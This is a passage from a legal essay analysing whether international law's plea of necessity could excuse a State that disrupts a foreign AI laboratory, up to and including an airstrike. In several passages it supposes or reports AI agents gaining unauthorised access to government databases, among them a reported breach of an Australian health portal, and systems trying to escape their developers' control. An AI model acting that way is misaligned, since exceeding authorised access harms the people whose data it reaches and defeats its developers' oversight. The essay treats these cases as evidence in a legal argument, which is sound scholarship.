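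The first description has much more support in current law, and an acting State that can prove only a 10% chance would probably lose. The outcome is less clear if the chance is 90%. A literal reading of "certain and inevitable" would exclude this case too, but a tribunal seems unlikely to read the phrase so literally with a million lives at stake.

### Does the precautionary principle lower the standard?

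The precautionary principle addresses this kind of uncertainty. Nagy compares it to insurance, because one accepts a modest loss now to guard against an enormous or irreversible one that may never happen. The court did not use the principle in its 1997 judgment, but other tribunals have since gone further, and one might argue that a court should now interpret "peril" in light of it.

Nagy's strongest authority is a 2011 advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It concerned States that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. The Chamber said these States must take precautions even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a far lower standard than "certain and inevitable", and a 10% chance of a million deaths would easily meet it.

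However, the Chamber was describing what a State must do about the companies it sponsors. It did not say that other States may break their obligations in order to stop the mining. The duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment likewise falls on the State that plans the activity. It makes sense to require less evidence when a State has to control its own projects than when it wants to break an obligation to another State. A State that restricts its own project bears most of the burden of a false alarm itself, whereas breaking an obligation places that burden on a State that may have done nothing wrong.

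The legal status of the precautionary principle also remains disputed. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle was part of customary law. Among the scholars Nagy reviews, Nicolas de Sadeleer considers it a customary norm, at least from a European perspective, whereas Caroline Foster found in 2011 only that it had "some legal effect". Nagy sees a general consensus that the principle exists, but admits that this falls far short of what the judges required of Hungary.

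Another difficulty is who may choose an acceptable level of risk. Nagy distinguishes risk assessment, which is largely scientific, from risk management, which is largely political. He quotes the European Commission, which in 2000 called the choice of an acceptable risk an "eminently political responsibility". If the acting State stops a foreign project, it makes this choice for the host State's people, who did not elect its government. This is a reason to insist on an objective standard rather than rely on each government's attitude to risk. But by allowing the project to continue, the host State has also made a choice for the acting State's people, so the argument does not clearly favour either side.

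Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. But they argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, and that it now extends to any existential risk to humanity, even where scientific certainty is lacking. In their view, this principle and the human right to life together oblige States to regulate the development of AI.

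Whether the principle extends this far is disputable, because the Rio Declaration refers only to protecting the environment. Even if the principle does extend this far, it does not change the standard for the plea of necessity. It would impose a duty on the host State, and a breach of that duty could justify countermeasures. This might help the acting State considerably, because it would have to prove that the host State had neglected its duty rather than that a catastrophe was nearly certain.

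Precaution would also apply to the interference, because a government that breaks into a system it does not fully understand may cause irreversible harm, for instance by disabling the safeguards that kept the system under control.

### What evidence about AI could establish

An acting State would probably begin with expert opinion. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also report estimates of a 10% or greater chance of a catastrophe that ends the human species.

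Such surveys are a good reason for governments to pay attention, but they are weak evidence for a plea of necessity. The researchers said that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, and a possibility is not enough. "This century" is also a long period for a danger that must be either near or inevitable. Most importantly, the respondents were asked about AI in general. They had not examined the laboratory that the acting State wants to stop, and in 2022 they could not have assessed a system whose training began years later.

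According to Druzin and colleagues, most of the experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim that it is highly probable. They say the risk is unclear and cannot be dismissed. That is a sensible argument for regulation, but it is close to the mere apprehension that the International Court of Justice found insufficient.

A government's official statements could also be used against it. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then the UK's Deputy Prime Minister, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A government that has said this can hardly dismiss the danger as fantasy when another State complains about a laboratory on its territory. But it has admitted only that there is a risk, not that a particular project will cause a disaster.

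The Danube case shows the risk of relying on political remarks as evidence of peril. In February 1991 the Czechoslovak President called the dams a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument which is against nature". The International Court of Justice mentioned this remark in its account of the facts, but not when it assessed the peril. The remark came too late to show what anyone knew in 1989, and it was a political judgment that offered no new measurements.

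Evidence about the particular system would be much more useful. The acting State would want test results showing that the system tries to escape its developers' control, that it can cause mass harm, and that the planned safeguards do not work. The laboratory's internal assessments would be especially persuasive, as would a report by the host State's experts, for the same reason that the New Zealand doctor mattered in the *Rainbow Warrior* case.

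The laboratory and the host State might refuse to share this material. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a State may rely more freely on indirect evidence when another State's exclusive control over its territory makes direct proof impossible, although the conclusion must still leave no room for reasonable doubt. The acting State could therefore argue from leaked documents, the behaviour of earlier systems or the host State's refusal to allow an inspection. This evidence might be persuasive in combination, although no single item would prove much.

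An actual incident would be a different kind of evidence. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaks into another country's government database while working on a harmless assignment, although nobody told it to do so or wished that country any harm. The incident would show that the developer's safeguards failed at least once and that such a system can cause harm across a border without hostile intent, so the host State could no longer say that the danger exists only in theory.

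The incident would also help to establish a peril of further intrusions by the same agent or a similar one. If the database held medical or tax records, such intrusions could be serious for many people, but they would not be a catastrophe. To argue from the intrusion to a peril of a million deaths, the acting State would need more evidence. It might have to show that the next system will be far more capable, that it will attempt something far more destructive, that the safeguards will fail again, and that nobody will stop it in time.

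Each step may be plausible and the whole chain still improbable. If, to take another invented figure, each of the four steps has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, or 41%

The acting State could persuade a tribunal that each step leading to the catastrophe was likely and still fail to show that the catastrophe itself was more likely than not.

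A series of incidents would be stronger evidence than a single one, particularly if the harm increased each time and the developer could neither explain nor prevent the failures. The acting State could then estimate how often safeguards fail from a record of incidents rather than rely on opinions. The host State would reply that the developer had corrected the faults, and the strength of the plea would depend on whether the latest tests confirmed this. A government worried about a foreign laboratory would therefore do better to press for access to those tests than to collect more forecasts about AI in general.

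## The only way, the balance of interests and the State's own contribution

An acting State that has proved a grave and imminent peril must still meet Article 25's conditions on alternatives, the balance of interests and the State's own contribution to the danger. Hungary failed on alternatives and contribution, but most of the guidance on these conditions comes from other cases.

### Other means, even expensive ones

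Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a State cannot plead necessity if other lawful means are available, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". These include cooperation with other States and action through international organisations. It is therefore not enough for a government to show that it had no other option when acting alone.

Necessity also covers only what the danger strictly requires. If interrupting the training for three weeks would give experts enough time to test the system, a State that keeps the project offline for a year cannot rely on necessity for the other 49 weeks.

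The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied the "only way" condition in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* in 1999. In October 1997, Guinean patrol boats had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker flagged in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea was enforcing its customs law up to 250 kilometres from its coast, far beyond the waters where the law of the sea allows this, and argued that untaxed fuel sales were costing it revenue it badly needed.

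The tribunal saw no evidence of a grave and imminent peril. It added that, however essential the revenue was, Guinea could not claim that extending its customs law so far out to sea was the only means of protecting it. It did not list the alternatives, but Guinea could, for example, have charged the fishing boats more for their licences.

The International Court of Justice faced a harder case in 2004, because lives were at stake. The UN General Assembly had asked it about the legal consequences of the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court rejected Israel's argument that the wall was self-defence against terrorist attacks, then considered necessity. It accepted that Israel faced "indiscriminate and deadly acts of violence" and had a right and a duty to protect its citizens, but it was not convinced that a wall "along the route chosen" was the only way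 to do so.

The reference to the route means that a State must compare its measure with milder versions of it, as well as with quite different measures. A wall on Israel's own territory would presumably have done much less harm to Palestinians.

The Court dealt with necessity in a single paragraph and did not say what else would have protected Israelis equally well. Judge Buergenthal, who cast the only vote against the main findings, objected that the Court lacked the facts it needed. This is a reasonable criticism of the reasoning, but the plea would still have failed, since a State that relies on necessity has to prove it. An acting State that kept its intelligence about the laboratory secret would have the same problem.

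The acting State would have several lawful means to consider. It could show the host government its evidence and ask for a pause, offer to pay for independent tests, or strengthen its own networks against the system. It could also go to the UN Security Council, which can order a State to stop an activity that threatens international peace. But the United States and China, which have the leading AI laboratories, can each veto such an order. The International Court of Justice can order urgent interim measures, but only if the host State has accepted its jurisdiction.

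If the host State has broken an obligation of its own, a countermeasure might give the acting State another lawful way to respond to the danger. A good legal case against the host State could therefore weaken the acting State's plea of necessity.

### How literally to take "only"

Under the commentary, only lawful alternatives count in deciding whether an act was the "only way". A literal reading would defeat nearly every plea. Suppose that the acting State could interrupt the training through either the laboratory's cloud provider or the controls of its cooling system, and that both intrusions would be unlawful but effective. Neither would literally be the only way, so the State would have a better defence if it had only one option. It would also make sense to require a State with several unlawful options to choose the least harmful.

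It is less clear whether the State must try a lawful means that will probably fail. Suppose that the catastrophe is certain unless somebody stops the project. Talks with the host government have a 30% chance of stopping it, and a secret intrusion has an 80% chance. If the acting State tries talks first, the laboratory will be warned and will secure its network, so that a later intrusion would have only a 40% chance. The chance of stopping the project by talking first is:

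0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58, or 58%

Talking first would thus raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 42%. If the duty to try talks is absolute, the law requires the State to accept this added risk. But if fear of losing surprise is enough to excuse a State from talks, any government planning a secret operation can use that excuse.

A lax reading of "only way" has a similar problem. If it means "the only reasonable way", governments will call alternatives unreasonable because they are expensive or politically difficult. Hungary could have argued this about treating river water, and Guinea about collecting its taxes closer to home.

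A middle reading seems best, under which a lawful alternative should defeat the plea if it had a real prospect of averting the peril in time, however expensive or inconvenient for the acting State. This respects the commentary's rule about cost without requiring a State to waste its last weeks on a hopeless negotiation. The result would depend heavily on timing. The State has time to try a two-month round of talks if the training starts in six months, but not if the training starts tomorrow and the host government has already refused three requests.

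### Four tribunals and one economic crisis

The arbitrations over Argentina's economic collapse show how much the interpretation of these conditions matters. A 1991 law had fixed the peso at one dollar. In the 1990s Argentina sold its gas networks to private companies, and American investors bought shares in those companies. Argentina promised to calculate gas tariffs in dollars and adjust them to American prices.

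Argentina's economy collapsed in December 2001. The government froze bank deposits, dozens of people died in riots, and the country had five presidents within two weeks. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the fixed exchange rate and converted the tariffs into pesos at the old rate. The peso then lost most of its value, and the investors' income in dollars fell with it.

The investors brought claims under an investment treaty between the United States and Argentina, before tribunals at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). The gas company CMS had already filed its request on 26 July 2001, according to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), and its case later came to include the emergency measures. Argentina pleaded necessity under customary international law and also relied on Article XI of the treaty, which allowed measures "necessary" for public order or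 for a State's essential security interests.

| Case | Were there other means? | Did Argentina contribute? | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (May 2005) | Yes | Yes, significantly | Committee criticised the reasoning in 2007 but let the finding on necessity stand |
| LG&E (October 2006) | No, a general recovery package was the only means | The investors had not proved it | No annulment decision |
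| Enron (May 2007) | Yes | Yes, substantially | Annulled in July 2010 |
| Sempra (September 2007) | Yes | Yes, substantially | Annulled in June 2010 |

In CMS, economists had proposed alternatives such as adopting the dollar outright or subsidizing those worst affected. The tribunal declined to decide which policy would have been better and concluded only that Argentina had other options. The Enron tribunal said that experience shows there are always many approaches to an economic crisis. If that is enough to defeat the plea, no government could ever rely on it in such a crisis.

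The LG&E tribunal accepted that Argentina could have designed its recovery plan in several ways, but found that the country needed an economy-wide response and that this had to address utility tariffs. The tribunals disagreed partly because they described the measure at different levels of generality. The CMS tribunal compared the tariff measures with other policies, while the LG&E tribunal considered whether Argentina needed some comprehensive package.

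The more general description would be dangerous in a case about a laboratory, because a State that had to show only that some interference was necessary could use the same finding to defend either a brief interruption or the destruction of the hardware. The Court's focus on the route of Israel's wall is a better model because it requires the State to justify the particular measure it chose.

The tribunals also disagreed about Argentina's contribution to the crisis. The CMS tribunal traced the crisis to government policies of the 1980s and 1990s and held that external shocks did not excuse those policies. The Enron tribunal added that it did not matter which administration was to blame, because the State must answer as a whole. The LG&E tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed, and it gave the government credit for trying to slow the crisis.

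Different arbitrators only partly explain the different outcomes, since Francisco Rezek sat in both CMS and LG&E, and Albert Jan van den Berg in both LG&E and Enron. The LG&E decision is weaker authority on Article 25 than it appears, because the tribunal relied mainly on Article XI of the treaty and used the ILC Articles as support.

A losing party at ICSID cannot appeal, but it can ask a new committee to annul the award on one of five narrow grounds. In CMS, Argentina relied on two of them, arguing that the tribunal had manifestly exceeded its powers and had failed to state its reasons. The committee included James Crawford, who had guided the ILC Articles to adoption as special rapporteur. It found that the tribunal had wrongly treated Article XI and Article 25 as the same test. A measure that satisfies Article XI does not breach the treaty, whereas Article 25 becomes relevant only after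 a breach. But an error of law is not a ground for annulment, so Argentina remained liable. The Sempra committee considered a similar mistake so serious that it annulled the whole award.

The Enron committee's decision is the most useful on Article 25 itself. The committee considered that the tribunal had adopted an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, instead of working out what the legal test required. The tribunal had not decided whether "only way" is literal, whether an alternative must be equally effective, or how much latitude a government has in choosing between measures. It also had not decided whether a State "contributes" to a crisis through well-meant policies that turn out badly. The committee did not settle these points either, so the annulment did not mean that Argentina's plea was sound.

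In a dispute over a laboratory, the host State could easily find an expert to testify that the acting State had other options. A tribunal would still have to decide whether those options were lawful and whether they could have worked in time.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Cooperation between the two leading AI powers is a real possibility. In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government calls it AI and promises the exchange "in November 2026".

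As of early October, the United States and China have agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents but have not said when it will start. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on what the channel could become. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for a notification to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such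 as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Suppose the host State is China and the acting State is the United States, or the reverse. The agreement does not require either government to pause a project, admit inspectors or even answer a warning. A hotline for incidents is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, but the acting State wants to stop the training before that happens. The existence of the talks would therefore not by itself defeat the plea.

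A State that ignores available talks probably cannot rely on necessity. If a government interfered with another State's laboratory a week before a scheduled meeting between them on AI risks, without having mentioned the laboratory, it could hardly claim that interference was the only way to address the danger. The unfinished channel between the two governments would not excuse its silence, because they have embassies and can raise an urgent danger at any time.

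If the acting State gave a detailed warning and the host government ignored it, the talks would strengthen the plea, because the State could prove with dates and documents that it had tried cooperation without success. A specific request in the warning, such as a one-month delay for joint tests, would also help, because a tribunal could more easily judge whether a refusal left any room for negotiation.

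Other governments are not part of this dialogue, but the danger may still affect them. VOA reports that Australia said an AI agent of the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. Australia would have to approach the US government directly. It could also ask another government to raise the matter in the talks, and a tribunal might well count that as cooperation too.

### What the host State would lose

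A measure can be too harmful to another State even if it is the only way to avert a peril. The text of Article 25 seems to set an absolute limit, because the measure must not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the host State or of the international community. The Commission's commentary instead describes a comparison, in which the protected interest must "outweigh all other considerations" on a reasonable assessment, not just in the acting State's view.

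An absolute limit on harm to the host State and a comparison of the interests at stake usually lead to the same result, but not always. Suppose that stopping a project would cause a ten-year depression in the host State and save a billion lives elsewhere. The plea would fail under an absolute limit, because the depression seriously impairs an essential interest, but it would probably succeed under a comparison. The comparison is more sensible for a catastrophe of this size, but it departs from the article's wording.

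The host State's losses would depend on the measure. The laboratory would lose money and time in a three-week interruption. Destroying the hardware could set the laboratory back by a year or more and disrupt hospitals or businesses that use the same data centre. If the host State's armed forces rely on the project, or the government expects to fall behind a military rival without it, the host State could argue that the measure threatens its security, which is an essential interest on any definition.

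The host State would also lose some control over what happens on its territory. But if every such loss counted as a serious impairment, necessity could never excuse a breach of sovereignty. It seems more reasonable to look at the actual effects of the intrusion, such as how long it lasted, what else it damaged and whether it put people in danger.

Tribunals have disagreed about whether a private company's losses also count. The Sempra tribunal held that it had to consider the investor's interests, since investors are the ultimate beneficiaries of an investment treaty. The LG&E tribunal considered only whether Argentina had seriously impaired another State's rights, and found that it had not. The duty not to intrude on foreign territory protects the host State, so a laboratory's losses should probably count only to the extent that they harm the country as a whole.

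The international community has an interest in preventing the catastrophe, but also in governments not breaking into each other's research facilities whenever they are alarmed. If the project is stopped, patients in many countries might also go without medicines the system would have helped to discover.

If the acting State has proved that the project would cause a global catastrophe, the interests look easy to compare. Manton describes necessity as the breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State", but here the host State is in the same danger as everyone else. Grotius's rule against taking from an owner in equal need still does not apply, because his owner needed the thing to survive, whereas losing the project would save the host State.

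Sloane is sceptical of such comparisons in general. In national law, a person who claims to have chosen the lesser evil can rely on a society's settled ranking of values, which a legislature and courts establish and the police enforce. Sloane doubts that general international law has a comparable ranking, and he notes that Mongolia warned during the drafting that it would be hard to balance one State's interests against international obligations.

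Sloane's objection carries little weight when the choice is between millions of lives and a company's profits. He himself observes that almost every national legal system values life above property. The objection is more serious when the host State can point to its defence or to lives the project might save, since no international legislature has decided, for example, how many deaths a State must risk to preserve another State's military security.

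Sloane also quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who wrote that the defence of necessity "is subjective as to facts" but "objective as to values". A defendant can therefore rely on it after misjudging the danger, but not after misjudging the relative value of the interests at stake, such as a life and a fence. Article 25 is stricter, because the acting State must also establish the danger objectively.

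The comparison also depends on how much of the danger the measure removes. Suppose a laboratory in a third State is six months behind and would build an equally dangerous system. Stopping the first project would then gain six months but would not prevent the catastrophe. That time could be extremely valuable if governments used it to agree on safeguards, but the acting State could not weigh the measure as if it saved every life at risk. The host State could also argue that its laboratory is the more careful one, and that the interference would give the lead to a more reckless competitor.

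### Chips, funding and a rival project

A State's own contribution to the danger defeats the plea only if it is "sufficiently substantial", not incidental or peripheral. The Commission's commentary sets this threshold but does not explain where the line is. Sloane adds that it is unclear whether the State must have been at fault. He thinks the article covers conduct regardless of fault, but doubts that a State which did nothing blameworthy should automatically lose the defence. Crawford suggested that the answer depends on which obligation the State has broken.

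Suppose a State's companies sell chips to the laboratory. The State acts when it licenses the exports, even though the private sales themselves are not its acts. If the companies supplied 5% of the chips and the laboratory could easily have bought those elsewhere, the State's contribution would be incidental. If they supplied 90% and nobody else could have replaced them, it would probably be substantial on a purely causal test. On a test of fault, what the government knew about the project when it granted the licences would also matter.

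A State that is a major supplier would also find it hard to show that interference was the only way, because it could usually cut off the supply lawfully. That might be enough to stop a project that needed new chips every month. If the laboratory already had all the chips it needed, the State would no longer have this alternative, but it would still have to answer for its earlier sales.

Funding would be a clearer case. A government that paid a third of the dangerous training run's cost would almost certainly have made a substantial contribution. A small grant ten years earlier for openly published basic research would not be enough.

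Contribution is harder to judge when the acting State has given the laboratory nothing but has competed with it by developing its own AI. The host State could still argue that the competition forced its companies to hurry and to shorten their safety tests. This argument would be quite strong if internal documents showed that the laboratory had dropped a six-month test because of the acting State's progress. Without such evidence, a tribunal might reasonably say that the host government and the laboratory made their own decisions. If competition alone counted as contribution, any country with an AI industry would have contributed to the dangers of every other country's projects.

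The Argentine awards on contribution are unfavourable to the racing State. The CMS tribunal treated two decades of general economic policy as a contribution to the crisis, although Argentina had not wanted one. By analogy, a long national policy of winning the AI race whatever the consequences might also count. If the Enron tribunal was right that the State must answer as a whole, a new government could not easily avoid this by blaming its predecessor.

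A State racing against the host State may also have a lawful alternative that other States lack, because it can offer to pause its own project if the host State does the same. If it never made this offer, the host State would argue that the acting State wanted to win the race rather than avert a catastrophe. An acting State that stopped its own comparable project before interfering abroad would be in a much better position, since it would have tried the obvious bargain and would gain less from delaying the host State's project.

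The bar on contribution could prevent the States most capable of disrupting a foreign AI laboratory from pleading necessity, because they are likely to have large AI industries of their own and so are the most likely to have contributed to the danger. A small country without such an industry may have a strong claim but no means of acting on it. If it asked a powerful State to act on its behalf, that State's own contribution could still bar the plea, even though the people it was protecting had done nothing to cause the danger.

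## Why necessity cannot excuse aggression, and whether it can excuse lesser force

The airstrike is the only one of the acting State's four measures that is indisputably a use of force. Suppose that the State could prove everything Article 25 requires: the training will almost certainly end in a catastrophe, the host government has refused every request, and only a missile can stop the project in time. Article 26 would still prevent necessity, or any other circumstance precluding wrongfulness, from excusing the breach of a peremptory norm. The ban on aggression is certainly such a norm. Lawyers disagree about whether the rest of the prohibition of force is also peremptory, and some think necessity could excuse a small strike that falls short of aggression.

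### The rule in Article 26

Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as a rule that the international community of States as a whole accepts and recognises as one from which no State may derogate. Only a later rule of the same rank can change it, and a treaty that conflicts with it is void. In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission found that relatively few rules had met this test. The rules it listed were the bans on aggression, torture, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery and racial discrimination, and the right of peoples to self-determination.

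Article 26 applies the same idea to defences. Since two States cannot authorise genocide by treaty, it would make little sense to let one of them excuse it by citing an emergency. The Commission gives the example of a State that commits genocide in response to genocide and tries to justify it as a countermeasure.

Article 26 leaves no room for weighing interests. If an airstrike breaches a peremptory norm, the plea fails however many people the strike would save. To rescue the plea, a lawyer has to argue that the strike breaches only an ordinary norm. Article 26 leaves that argument open because it does not determine whether a State has breached a peremptory norm. For example, foreign troops who enter a country with its valid consent do not breach the prohibition of force, so their government needs no excuse.

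### An argument for a limited exception

The acting State's lawyer could argue in four steps:

1. Article 26 protects only peremptory norms.
2. The ban on aggression is peremptory, but the rest of the prohibition of force is not.
3. A narrow strike on one facility is not aggression.
4. The UN Charter does not itself exclude the plea of necessity.

The State must establish all four premises. Doing so would show only that Article 25 is available, and the State would still have to meet each of the article's conditions.

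Scholars have defended versions of this argument for other dangers. The Hungarian lawyer Gábor Kajtár surveys them to refute them in *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations* (2021). John-Alex Romano wanted to allow unilateral force against non-State groups because of the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Ian Johnstone defended the plea of necessity as a basis for humanitarian intervention. Maria Agius accepts it for limited operations to protect a State's citizens abroad. Andreas Laursen argued that, given the new forms of terrorism, the general prohibition of force could no longer count as peremptory after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Laursen's reasoning, at least as Kajtár summarises it, is the weakest of these, because a new danger may be a good reason to change a rule but does not show that States have changed it.

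Louise Arimatsu (2013), in *The Law of State Responsibility in Relation to Border Crossings*, makes the case in more detail, using the example of a State under attack from an armed group in another country whose government neither stops the group nor admits foreign troops. Most governments in this position claim self-defence. She thinks this claim fits badly because the Charter's drafters designed self-defence for attacks by States, so the victim has to stretch the evidence to connect the group with the government of the territory, a connection the plea of necessity does not require.

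Arimatsu's example is Turkey's 1995 campaign against bases of the Kurdistan Workers' Party in northern Iraq. Turkey told the Security Council that Iraq could not control the area because of a no-fly zone, and it did not accuse Iraq of wrongdoing. Turkey never expressly pleaded necessity, but Arimatsu finds its explanation closer to necessity than to self-defence.

Arimatsu's argument is attractive in the laboratory case because the host State there may also be blameless. But she writes about groups that chose violence and have already attacked somebody, whereas the laboratory's staff have attacked no one. An acting State that relied on her argument would have to extend it to a company doing work that its own government allows.

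The first premise is a correct reading of Article 26. But it proves less than it seems to, because Article 25 separately bars the plea when the obligation itself excludes necessity, and this applies even to norms that are not peremptory.

### How much of the ban on force is peremptory?

Both sides quote the Commission's 1980 report, which accompanied the first draft of the article on necessity. Kajtár relies on a passage in which the Commission singled out one obligation as peremptory "beyond doubt in all events", namely each State's duty not to commit "any forcible violation" of another State's territory or independence. A missile of any size that lands on foreign soil seems to fit these words.

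Arimatsu relies on a different passage, in which the Commission mentioned coercive actions on foreign territory that "serve only limited intentions and purposes", unlike true aggression. Its examples included raids to forestall an attack by an armed group, pursuit of criminals across a border and rescue of people held by hostile forces. It also mentioned action "to eliminate or neutralize a source of troubles" that threatened to spread across the frontier, which could almost describe a strike on the laboratory. Roberto Ago, then the special rapporteur, had warned that treating every use of force as a breach of a peremptory norm might go beyond what States accepted at the time.

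The two passages are hard to reconcile. The first goes on to mention States that had used necessity to justify "aggression, conquest and forcible annexation", so the Commission may have been thinking mainly of large operations when it wrote "any". The second raises the possibility that a lesser incursion breaches no peremptory norm, but the Commission then left the matter to the bodies that interpret the Charter. According to Kajtár, Romano and Johnstone both rely on the Commission's failure to classify the whole prohibition as peremptory. That failure gives them little support, because the Commission declined to decide the question.

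The International Court of Justice came closer to an answer in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the contras, a rebel force. In Kajtár's reading of paragraph 190, the Court agreed with both parties that Article 2(4) of the Charter, the general prohibition of force, is peremptory.

This reading is a little too strong. In that paragraph the judges were showing that the prohibition is a rule of custom. As evidence, they cited an earlier statement by the International Law Commission that the Charter's law on force is a clear example of a peremptory rule, along with similar remarks in the parties' written arguments. They did not need to decide whether the statement was right, but they gave no hint of doubting it. The paragraph is therefore reasonable support for the wider view, though it is not a ruling.

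In the next paragraph the Court distinguished the gravest forms of force, which amount to an armed attack, from less grave ones. Arimatsu cites this distinction as a sign that the prohibition need not have the same rank for all uses of force. But the Court drew it to determine when a State may use force in self-defence. A State may have no right to respond with force to a minor incursion even if the rule against minor incursions is peremptory.

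The Commission's 2001 list of peremptory norms includes the ban on aggression but not the wider ban on force, which at first sight helps the acting State. Elsewhere in the commentary, the Commission supported the peremptory status of the ban on aggression by citing the Nicaragua judgment and statements by governments at the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention. Kajtár argues that both sources concern the general prohibition on force in Article 2(4). He adds that a peremptory ban on all unlawful force would include a peremptory ban on aggression, so the Commission could name aggression without denying the wider rule.

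The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) did not settle whether force short of aggression breaches a peremptory norm. The first norm in their annex is again the prohibition of aggression. Herbert, writing about the war in Ukraine, could leave the question open because that war is aggression in any case.

The annex omits the general prohibition of force, but this is weak evidence that the prohibition is not peremptory. In 2019 the International Law Commission agreed to list only norms that it had already referred to as peremptory, so it did not review every candidate afresh. The general prohibition would also have qualified on Kajtár's reading of the 1980 report. The Commission may have preferred the narrower formula because nobody disputes it.

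Some writers think that the general prohibition on force cannot logically be peremptory. Ulf Linderfalk, whom Arimatsu quotes, points out that a peremptory norm allows no derogation, so if the ban on force as such were peremptory, a State could not lawfully use force in self-defence, which the Charter allows. Rosalyn Higgins, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, made a similar point about a rule that prohibits force in one article and permits it in another.

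The obvious answer is to define the peremptory rule as prohibiting only *unlawful* force, so that self-defence does not derogate from it. Arimatsu replies that the definition would then have to include every condition on self-defence, and that lawyers still argue about those conditions. This seems a minor difficulty, since most rules remain valid even though lawyers dispute their exact limits.

A more serious difficulty is that defining unlawful force requires listing the exceptions, and the two sides would list different ones. Kajtár would include self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. A supporter of the plea would want to add necessity, or at least deny that the list is closed. The definition of the peremptory norm then depends on what the Charter allows, so the second premise cannot be settled without the fourth.

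Arimatsu cites James Green's finding that surprisingly few States have explicitly declared the general prohibition on force peremptory. This leaves a gap in the case for treating it as peremptory, because Article 53 requires acceptance by the community of States as a whole. Yet she concedes that most experts, including Crawford, consider it peremptory. The acting State could argue in good faith that only the prohibition of aggression has that status, but it would be taking the minority position.

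### One missile and the definition of aggression

The UN General Assembly (1974) adopted a definition of aggression to guide the Security Council. The preamble describes aggression as "the most serious and dangerous form of the illegal use of force", which implies that less serious forms exist. The acting State would argue that its strike is one of these less serious forms.

The list of acts of aggression in Article 3 of the definition works against a State pleading necessity. One entry covers bombardment of another State's territory by a State's armed forces, or the use of "any weapons" against that territory. That entry sets no minimum number of bombs and makes no exception for targets that the attacker considers dangerous, so an airstrike on a laboratory plainly fits it.

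But the list is subject to Article 2, which contains a test of gravity. Under that article, the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, which suffices unless rebutted. The Security Council may still conclude that other relevant circumstances make a finding of aggression unjustified, including the fact that the acts or their consequences "are not of sufficient gravity".

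The scale of the strike would therefore matter. If a single missile hits an empty server hall and nobody is hurt, the Council could reasonably find the strike insufficiently grave. If 30 missiles level the whole site, kill 200 employees and cut off power to a city, the same finding would be absurd. Most realistic strikes would fall between these two cases, and the definition sets no threshold for deaths or destruction.

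The acting State would also want its purpose considered, since it aims to prevent a disaster, not to seize territory or topple a government. The phrase "other relevant circumstances" is broad enough to include purpose. But under Article 5 of the definition, no consideration, "whether political, economic, military or otherwise", can justify aggression.

A State's purpose might still help to show what kind of act it committed. A bomber that strays off course may do as much damage as one that opens an invasion, but nobody would classify the two acts alike. But if the State argues that a strike that killed 200 people was not grave because it saved a million, it is using its purpose as a justification while calling it a circumstance. The State would be safer relying on the physical facts.

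The acting State also cannot rebut the prima facie evidence of aggression by deciding for itself that the strike was minor, because the definition gives the Security Council the power to reach a contrary conclusion. If the Council is deadlocked, that evidence remains. A permanent member could veto a resolution condemning its own strike, but the veto would not be a finding that the strike lacked gravity. An international court with jurisdiction might still make its own assessment of the strike's gravity.

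The third premise is thus true of some strikes, but not of every attack on a single facility. The gravity of an attack depends on its consequences as well as on the number of targets, and one building can contain hundreds of people or run services for millions.

### Does the Charter leave room for necessity?

Article 25(2)(a) bars the plea when the obligation itself excludes necessity, and the Commission accepts that an obligation can do this by implication. This bar applies whether or not the obligation is peremptory. Even if the acting State proved that only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory and that its strike was too small to be aggression, it would still have breached Article 2(4) of the Charter, and its plea would fail if the Charter excludes necessity.

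The Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack and when the Security Council authorises it. Kajtár argues that these are the only exceptions. He reads Article 2(4) as intended to prevent even the slightest violence between States, not merely to keep it from growing. Excusing small uses of force would therefore defeat the rule, whereas excusing a late payment leaves the duty to pay largely intact.

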